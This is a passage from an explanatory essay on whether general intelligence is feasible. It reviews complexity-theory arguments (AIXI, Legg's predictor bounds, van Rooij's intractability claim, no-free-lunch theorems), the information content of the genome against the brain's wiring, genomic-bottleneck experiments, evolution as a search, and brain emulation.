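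Trying every program in turn is a search of this second kind, because there are $2^\ell$ programs of $\ell$ bits. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, but there are already too many programs of that length to try, so blind search fails long before it reaches an interesting one. The mathematical arguments below are about whether a search for general intelligence can do much better.

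### AIXI and the cost of considering every program

Hutter set out to define an ideally intelligent agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. The agent, AIXI, and its environment take turns: the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Before each action, AIXI picks the plan

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(p,q).$$

Here $q$ runs over all the programs that could have produced everything the agent has observed so far, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $R(p,q)$ is the reward that plan $p$ would collect up to some horizon if $q$ were the true environment. The weight halves with every extra bit, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This one line is the complete definition, and Hutter argues that playing games, minimising functions and learning from examples are all special cases of it.

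No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because some of the programs in the sum run forever without producing another output, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but the series converges extremely slowly and nobody can tell when it has settled. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff showed in 2003 that any predictor with the same guarantee as his must also be uncomputable, so every statistical procedure that people can run makes infinitely many errors on some sequences.

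Hutter's method for matching any program of a given length and speed is a bounded version of AIXI. With a limit of $\ell$ bits on the length of a program and $t$ steps on its running time, it works as follows:

1. List every string of a chosen length $\ell_P$ and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. Of the programs with such a proof, discard any longer than $\ell$ bits.
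3. In each round, run all the remaining programs for at most $t$ steps.
4. Take the action proposed by the program that claims the highest reward.

The method is guaranteed to match only programs that have a proof of the required kind. It needs about $2^\ell \cdot t$ steps per round, after a set-up of about $\ell_P \cdot 2^{\ell_P}$ steps. The set-up usually takes more steps than a round, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Even if every program had 100 bits or fewer and answered in a single step, one round would take those 40,000 years.

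The algorithm is tiny because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits, so a design for general intelligence can be very short if its running time doesn't matter. Hutter uses this to argue against the common view that intelligence is inherently complicated, though he accepts that a practical system would need special-purpose methods to reduce the computation. He thinks removing the factor $2^\ell$ without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. He also worries that evolution, itself an enormous search, may have stored information in human genes that a short algorithm would take too long to rediscover.

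The factor $2^\ell$ comes from treating every program as a candidate, and it is not a lower bound on the computation other methods need. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, yet developers routinely train networks of that size, because training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in a direction that reduces the error. The difficulty of a search therefore depends much less on the number of candidates than on whether a partly successful design indicates how to improve it. No one has proved whether partly successful designs for general intelligence do so.

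### Why powerful predictors cannot be short

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, ruled out one version of the idea that a short program a computer can run could learn nearly as widely as Solomonoff's ideal predictor. He considered predictors that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

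Legg's theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself be at least about $n$ bits long. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor $P$.
2. Build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what $P$ predicts from the bits before it.
3. $P$ gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
4. A program can generate the sequence by running $P$ and flipping its answers. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most the length of $P$ plus a constant $c$.
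5. If $P$ learns everything up to complexity $n$, this sequence must be more complex than $n$, so $P$ is longer than $n - c$.

Random guessing does not help $P$, because one can build the sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit $P$ is less likely to guess. The bound is nearly exact, since Legg describes a predictor that succeeds with only slightly more than $n$ bits.

Other results in the same paper weaken the case that a general intelligence must be enormously complicated. A short predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. More importantly, a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate using fewer than $2^n$ steps for the $n$th bit, once $n$ is large enough. Only sequences that keep exceeding this limit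 can require a long predictor. At $n = 300$ the limit is about $10^{90}$ steps, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute, and a person would probably never need to predict one.

The short predictor is no use in practice either. Like AIXI, it has a short design but takes far too long, because it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. By such a measure, a predictor that can handle every source up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. This limits universal prediction, but people do not handle every source either.

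A long program is also only a serious obstacle if the information in it is hard to obtain. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 trillion bits, nearly all of which come from training rather than from its designers.

Legg then uses an argument like Gödel's to show that we cannot use mathematics to identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose that a consistent formal system proved, for some large $n$, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. A short program could list the system's proofs in order, stop at the first such proof and print the predictor. The program needs only the system's rules and the number $n$, which takes about $\log n$ bits. But no program much shorter than $n$ bits can print such a predictor, so for large $n$ this is a contradiction. Beyond a threshold that Legg puts at around $n = 1{,}000$, these predictors exist,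 but the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

Legg concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful prediction algorithms, and that developing them must become mainly a matter of experiment. This is a limited setback, because engineers can build and test a system without proving that it is general, as AI developers already do. It is also doubtful that logic prevents anyone from deciding whether a given machine is intelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) finds that Rice's theorem, which concerns what no program can decide about the behaviour of all other programs, does not in general rule this out.

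### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and say they have proved that creating human-level AI by machine learning is nevertheless intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, present or future. A situation $s$ is a string of up to $n$ bits, and a behaviour is one of a finite set $B$. In each situation, people might show any of the behaviours in a smaller set $B_s$. The engineer can draw as many examples as time allows from the distribution $D$ of human situations and behaviours, and has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

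$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. These requirements are very weak. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is $1/n$, a program that was right 51% of the time would pass at $n = 100$.

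The proof depends on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives random samples of pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a vast class of other problems, many of which have resisted decades of effort. Computer scientists treat NP-hard problems as intractable, on the assumption known as P ≠ NP. The argument then runs:

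1. Suppose that some fast method $M$ solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to $M$, with $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that $M$ returns on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. So there is no such $M$.

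van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, they argue, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and put them together would have solved the original problem.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in step 2. Step 1 supposes that $M$ can learn human behaviour, but step 2 requires it to learn from whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these need not resemble anything people do. A method could easily learn human behaviour and still fail on those samples. The appendix to the proof does require $M$ to work "regardless of the distribution", but that turns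 Dr. Ingenia's task into learning arbitrary functions from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn this way.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The argument would also "prove" that no machine can learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. A class of problems can be intractable even though some problems in it are easy. For example, satisfying a list of logical conditions is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if each condition involves only two variables.

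Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes functions too hard to learn, such as the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the output, and it would be odd to count that failure against a machine. People learn ciphers by reading the instructions rather than by studying thousands of scrambled messages, and a program can read instructions too.

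Applying the theorem to human behaviour also conflicts with experience. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even in passages thousands of words long. This would be surprising if the theorem applied, given how low its bar for success is. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that such success is possible in simple situations but cannot scale to situations of human complexity. But the theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit and doesn't give a size at which failure must begin, so it can't support a forecast about the next few decades.

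In their later review *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as settled and write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. The review does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Guerzhoy mentions one possible defence, that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction is significant. The restriction excludes some distributions but still allows countless others that no human population would produce.

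None of this shows that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would require an exact mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems are older and more often cited. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well if all problems are equally likely.

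To see why, suppose that four objects each have a hidden label, 0 or 1, and that all 16 possible labellings are equally likely. A learner sees three of the labels and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the three are, two labellings fit them, one in which the fourth label is 0 and one in which it is 1. Every rule for guessing is therefore right half the time, whether it extends the pattern in the first three labels or deliberately breaks it.

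Real-world problems clearly don't arise in this way, though general intelligence would be severely limited if they did. With 1,000 objects, fewer than one labelling in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than the plain list of labels, so almost all the problems in the average are noise. Photographs and sentences, by contrast, contain so much regularity that ordinary software can compress them heavily.

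The theorems therefore have the same weakness as the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, since neither uses any facts about the world people live in. The theorems average over all possible problems, while the proof requires a method that works for every distribution, including the worst. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves note that some methods can outperform others on average once problems have more structure.

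The theorems do establish that a learner needs a built-in preference among explanations, called an inductive bias, and that this bias has to suit the problems the learner will meet. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is one example. Another is built into the convolutional neural network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image and produced the early success on ImageNet. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right biases for AGI, but points out that no theorem proves they won't.

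### Do hard problems limit what intelligence can gain?

Another argument from complexity is that even if people find a working design, very advanced AI would change little. Gwern reconstructs it from essays by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. On this argument, the resources needed for most important tasks rise steeply with the size of the problem, so a much more intelligent agent could solve only slightly larger problems, for slightly larger rewards.

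The arithmetic can be striking. Suppose that the cost doubles with each unit of problem size, and that a machine can just manage size 40, which takes about a trillion steps. A machine a million times faster can do $2^{20}$ times as much work, near enough, and so it gets only to size 60. With other rates of growth, the same speed-up buys very different amounts:

| How the cost grows with size $n$ | Largest size before | Largest size after a millionfold speed-up |
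|---|---|---|
| In proportion to $n$ | 40 | 40 million |
| As $n^2$ | 40 | 40,000 |
| As $n^3$ | 40 | 4,000 |
| By 10% with each unit | 40 | about 185 |
| Doubling with each unit | 40 | 60 |

Even the last row doesn't imply that machines must stay below human level, because brains face the same limits. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that machines would need only better imperfect shortcuts to surpass people, not quick solutions to every hard problem. The argument concerns how much is left to gain beyond human ability, and its strength depends on how many important tasks resemble the last row.

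Gwern's best reply is that people rarely need exact answers to the hardest cases. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Planning software has solved problems with more than a million variables and over 100 million logical conditions. Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, but AI systems now predict protein structures very well without simulating the chemistry exactly. Gwern's reply holds for many practical tasks, but not all. Some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate, and cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in typical cases.

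Changing the problem also works, within limits. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors to make up for poor vision, and a warehouse can put markings on the floor so that its robots can always locate themselves. Designers can only do this where they control the setting, and they don't control the weather or an opponent who is trying to make the problem harder.

Gwern's argument from faster code, specialised chips and bigger budgets is weaker. Complexity theory ignores such constant factors, which can amount to several orders of magnitude. They help a lot if the computation required grows as a power of $n$, but if it doubles with each unit increase in $n$, even a trillionfold improvement only raises the largest solvable $n$ from 40 to 80. Copying has the same weakness when the task is one large problem, but most work consists of many separate problems of moderate size, and a million copies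 of a capable program can work on a million of them at once.

In contests, a small advantage can decide the outcome. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016, with an expected score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Smaller advantages also grow over a match. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches. So a slightly better trader or negotiator could end up with most of the rewards. But a slightly better scientist would not necessarily cure a disease, because that requires solving the problem, not just outperforming a rival.

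Naam applied the same reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes $N^2$ units of work, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. That successor could design one only 1.19 times as intelligent as the team. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. The model also assumes that the resources for each attempt stay fixed. If they can grow, the formula sets no upper limit on intelligence, but each doubling takes four times the resources of the one before.

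## What biology shows about how complicated the design must be

No theorem establishes how much information a design for general intelligence must contain, but we can measure one working example, the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts, and the genome a person inherits would fit on a memory stick. The futurist Ray Kurzweil infers that the brain's design can't be very complicated. Biologists have objected strongly. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "design" to mean both what a brain inherits and what it ends up containing.

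### How much a genome can hold

The human genome is a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits to record, which gives

$$\frac{3.1\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} \approx 775\ \text{million bytes},$$

or 775 megabytes. Kurzweil, who starts from 800, argues that lossless compression would bring this down to about 50 because the genome is so repetitive. He assigns half of that to the brain and equates those 25 megabytes with a million lines of code. His estimate has varied: he gave 23 megabytes for the whole genome in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes a range of 30 to 100 from his book.

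A figure of around 50 megabytes is reasonable because much of the genome seems to do nothing. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves 8.2% of it, or about 64 megabytes. Lossless compression doesn't get the whole genome anywhere near that size. Specialist programs for DNA save only about a fifth, because most of the repeated stretches have mutated and no longer match exactly.

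Listing the brain's connections would take far more information than the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumes $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. Identifying one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so the full list needs $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even if every base pair described wiring.

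A small animal's genome can be large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds some 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times larger, too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to supply rules from which the wiring grows. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size.

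AI developers also write short code that produces a large model. The parameters of the language model mentioned earlier hold 1.6 trillion bits. If the code that defines and trains it takes up one megabyte (an assumption for illustration), the finished model is 200,000 times the size of the code.

| System | Design | Finished network | Network ÷ design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 200 million bits of genome | about 90,000 bits | 0.0005 |
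| Human brain | 6.2 billion bits of genome | 3.7 million billion bits | 600,000 |
| Language model | 8 million bits of code | 1.6 trillion bits | 200,000 |

The code, the training text and the random numbers used in training together determine a language model. A genome corresponds roughly to the code and a person's experience to the text, but a genome also supplies knowledge that a language model has to get from data. Zador points out that spiders are born ready to hunt, and that deer mice build the burrows of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them.

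### What the genome leaves out

In August 2010, after press reports of a talk by Kurzweil, the biologist PZ Myers wrote *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which called the idea that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false". In his account, a genome holds molecular tools and the logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. He argued that the brain emerges as billions of cells interact, so the genome is only the data and development is the program. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does through experiments and could not have inferred its role from the sequence.

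Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He meant only that the genome limits how much information a brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of a process if later steps keep adding information. Similarly, he argued, the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not show that all the software it runs must be simple. He agreed that the cortex has a repeating structure, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is also unique in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify.

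The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). In his view, a brain does not exist until it interacts with its environment, because the visual cortex needs stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. He added that each copy of a module has its own pattern of connections to other regions and to the body, so "repeat a billion times" is an inadequate description.

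It helps to write the claim as an inequality. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, the same measure of complexity that Legg used for sequences. Then, roughly,

$$K(\text{brain}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{egg cell}) + K(\text{surroundings}) + K(\text{chance}) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ covers the laws of chemistry. Myers is right that the genome limits only the first term. But the other terms may not contain much design. Chance adds a huge amount of information about where each branch of each neuron happens to go, yet identical twins differ in such details and both grow up intelligent. What the surroundings add is largely what people mean by learning, and an AI system can get its own version from training data. That also blunts the analogy with the processor. Myers joked that nobody can buy the human operating system in a shop, but language models have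 picked up a good deal of what people know by training on what people write. The egg cell is harder to dismiss, because a genome does nothing without a working cell to read it, and nobody has a good measure of how much information the cell contributes.

Kurzweil's figure of 25 megabytes is defensible as a rough size for the inherited information specific to the brain, but his conversion of it into a million lines of code is not. Genes instruct a cell through chemistry that depends on how proteins fold and bind, and an equivalent in an ordinary programming language might be much longer or shorter. A short description can also take enormous effort to decode, as Myers's protein examples illustrate.

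### The complexity brake

The following year, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They call this the complexity brake, and expect it to prevent the steady acceleration that Kurzweil's forecasts require. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the argument in steps. Software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves think all three are unlikely by 2045.

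In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast the identical transistors of a computer with a brain in which "every individual structure and neural circuit has been individually refined by evolution" and by the environment. Within days, Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that they had ignored the arguments in his book, which include the genome estimate. That estimate undermines their claim, because the whole genome has about one bit for every 16,000 connections, so evolution cannot have tuned the circuits one by one. Myers's snowflakes also count against the claim, because if the genome doesn't specify the differences between neurons, natural selection didn't design them individually.

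The brake doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns how fast people come to understand something, not how large it is. Neither side measured that speed. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no baseline for how much neuroscientists already knew. AI Impacts makes the same complaint about Allen, because without comparable measures of progress it is hard to tell whether slow work will reach a given point by a given date.

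Later progress mostly followed the third route. Allen and Greaves wrote that people could not create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since built systems that prove open conjectures and write working software, using a training procedure and a great deal of data rather than a theory of cognition. The forecast for 2045 cannot be checked yet, but its premise that capable software requires advances in neuroscience first looks wrong. Novella's example of a problem that gets steeply harder was speech recognition, where returns were diminishing in 2010. Progress with the existing method had slowed, but a few years later neural networks made speech recognition far more accurate.

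### Networks that grow from a small genome

Zador calls the squeeze between a small genome and a large brain the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be useful. A genome too small to list connections has to store general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new circumstances. The limit doesn't seem to come from chemistry, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. (The lungfish is also a good reason not to treat the size of a genome as a measure of intelligence.)

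*The Genomic Code* (2024), by Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney, takes a position between Kurzweil's and Myers's. It describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism that development has to decode, rather than a picture of the brain or a mere list of parts. Genes and the regulatory links between them form a network, and natural selection adjusts the strengths of the links roughly as training adjusts a neural network's parameters.

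Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether so small a code can specify a network that works from the start. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the connection strengths of a larger one, as follows:

1. Give every neuron in the large network a short binary label.
2. Train the large network briefly on its task.
3. Train the small network to predict each connection strength from the labels of the two neurons it joins.
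4. Replace all the connections in the large network with the small network's predictions.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat hundreds of times.

On handwritten digits, a large network with 636,010 parameters reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a version of the large network that scored 94% with no further training. A genomic network with 613 parameters generated a version that scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, so the exact arrangement mattered. On small colour photographs, a network generated with 92-fold compression scored 76%, compared with 89% for ordinary training. On the video game BeamRider, performance barely changed up to about 3,500-fold compression.

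These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000, and the tasks are simple. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method should do better on larger networks, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. However, this argument rests on a calculation about the length of the labels and has not yet been demonstrated on large networks. On the photographs, the generated networks had a better starting point but learned no faster than others. On new tasks, compressed wiring from the digits slowed learning on pictures of clothing, while compressed wiring from the photographs helped with house numbers as much as the uncompressed original did.

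*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the argument about repeated modules. The researchers train a network to remember a stream of bits, and each time the task gets harder they add a copy of a module of 20 to 80 neurons. The copies are identical inside, but earlier work had found that the links between them could not just be duplicated. With the largest modules and a memory of 40 bits, there are about 243,000 of these links, so setting each one separately would take a lot of information. A genomic network with three layers of 16 neurons could generate them all, and its number of parameters hardly grew as the task got harder. The links it produced were similar, but not identical, from module to module. So Novella is right that repeating a module isn't enough, but in this case specifying the variations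 took very little extra information.

Other versions of the idea store less exact instructions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one in which the small network encodes a probability distribution for each connection, and the connection is then drawn at random from that distribution. Real development is also partly random.

All of this is evidence that a compact design can produce a capable network, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can find such a design without a long search. Shuvaev and colleagues found their small networks by training the large ones over and over on the full task, so they needed that search to get the compressed code. Evolution may have produced the human genome through a similarly long search.

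### Evolution as a search

Zador describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, natural selection changes the genome that the next generation starts with. According to Zador, the outer loop has drawn on the life experience of countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Training a neural network from random parameters has to do the work of both loops.

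The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two ways of making that argument precise.

One is to rerun evolution on computers. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about $10^{25}$, allowing $10^{24}$ for insects and the rest for other animals. Simulating each with a very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and fitting a billion years into one year multiplies that by a billion:

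$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how neurons are modeled. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached $10^{16}$, and they concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not be enough. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as its arms races between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. Researchers have also had little success with imitations of evolution that need less computation. Barabási and colleagues, in *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), note that nobody had managed to use artificial evolution to discover powerful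 architectures systematically.

Developers today use training methods that calculate how to adjust every parameter at each step, whereas natural selection gets little more information from each life than how many offspring it left. The computation needed to replay evolution is therefore a poor guide to how much training requires.

The other version claims only that intelligence can't be very hard to find if evolution found it. Shulman and Bostrom object that we would observe this success however unlikely it was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets.

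How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each in a numbered room, and you wake in one of the rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so before seeing your room number you consider the two outcomes equally likely. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, which makes the thousand people 100 times as likely as the ten. In the case of evolution, it favours easy intelligence over the one-in-$10^{1000}$ hypothesis by a factor of $10^{1000}$. That would settle the matter with almost no biological evidence, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. It would also make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many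 observers like you, provided you gave the idea any chance at all.

Under self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because any observers would find intelligence among their own ancestors. They wouldn't necessarily find it in other lineages, so the useful evidence is whatever evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses separately evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also very clever. So a good part of the path to human intelligence was probably not a fluke. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so that step could have taken extraordinary luck. Nothing else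 on Earth has evolved human-level intelligence either, though people may have prevented it by occupying the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record is still compatible with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve, but that it rules out many particular ways it could be hard, and should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

Hutter worries that evolution stored information that would take too long to rediscover, which is a more specific version of the hard case. His example is the number Ω, whose first $n$ binary digits encode the answers to $2^n$ problems that no general method can solve. The time needed to compute those digits grows faster than any computable function of $n$. The genome's small size doesn't remove this worry, because even a few hundred bits of this kind in our genes could be infeasible to compute.

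There are two reasons not to worry too much about how complicated the design must be. If physics is computable, evolution can't have found anything that would take more computation to rediscover than simulating evolution itself, though that limit is absurdly high. More usefully, engineers don't have to start from nothing. Hutter himself says one could add the information in our genes or brains to an AI system, and objects only that this would leave no simple formal definition of intelligence, which developers can do without. They already train models on text written by people, who carry whatever information evolution stored, and some of it presumably shows in what they write.

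### From other primates to people

The available evidence suggests that the last step, from apes to people, didn't require a new kind of brain, so it may not be a separate and difficult design problem. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what the pattern in other primates predicts for a primate brain of that size. By this measure, ours is a scaled-up primate brain. Zador goes further and says there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, although people do have some genes, and perhaps some cell types, of their own. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because neuroscientists don't yet know all the principles that a mouse's brain uses.

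He also argues from timing that language and reasoning may have been fairly easy to add, since the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago and modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. The objection about observers applies here too, but it only partly defeats the argument. If the step from early mammals to people were so unlikely that it almost never happened, then on the rare planets where it did, it would be about equally likely to happen at any point in the time available. If that time was about a billion years, the chance of finishing within the first 100 million would be one in ten, so the early finish is mild evidence that the step was not so hard.

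Zador concluded that AI should first aim to match a mouse, and that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond that. In 2019 he judged that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models then improved enormously at language and reasoning, well before any robot could match a mouse at moving through the world. This is evidence against his view that only a machine built much like a brain could match people, but it is not conclusive, because the models learned from what human brains had produced.

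The human brain is larger than those of other primates but of the same general kind, which suggests that extra size helped our ancestors. This doesn't show whether each extra billion neurons added as much ability as the last, and people also had language and culture to build on.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

The remaining route on Allen and Greaves's list is whole brain emulation, which would duplicate a brain by scanning it in enough detail to reproduce its activity on a computer. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that this makes the complexity brake irrelevant, because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply with an analogy, reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its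 flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Evidence from the worm supports them so far. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce all its behaviour from the map, which omits the strengths of the connections and the effects of many chemical signals. Maps of larger brains have come quickly since. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 another project, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a goal Zador had called ambitious six years earlier. That volume contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections.

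Copying a brain avoids the search for a compact design, but it requires capturing the 460 terabytes of wiring instead of the 775 megabytes of genome. The wiring would be easy to store, since it would fit on a few dozen hard drives, but it is hard to obtain. The images of the cubic millimetre of mouse brain alone took up more than a petabyte (a thousand terabytes). A human brain is about a million times larger, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce over a billion terabytes.

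The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Slow progress may therefore partly reflect a shortage of effort, though the fly and mouse maps took large teams and cover only the anatomy.

A successful emulation would give its owners a general intelligence whose design they still did not understand. They could copy it, and run it faster if they had the hardware. To make it more intelligent, they would have to experiment on it or come to understand its design, which is the slow work Allen and Greaves had in mind.

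## Measurements of hardware and the physical limits of computing

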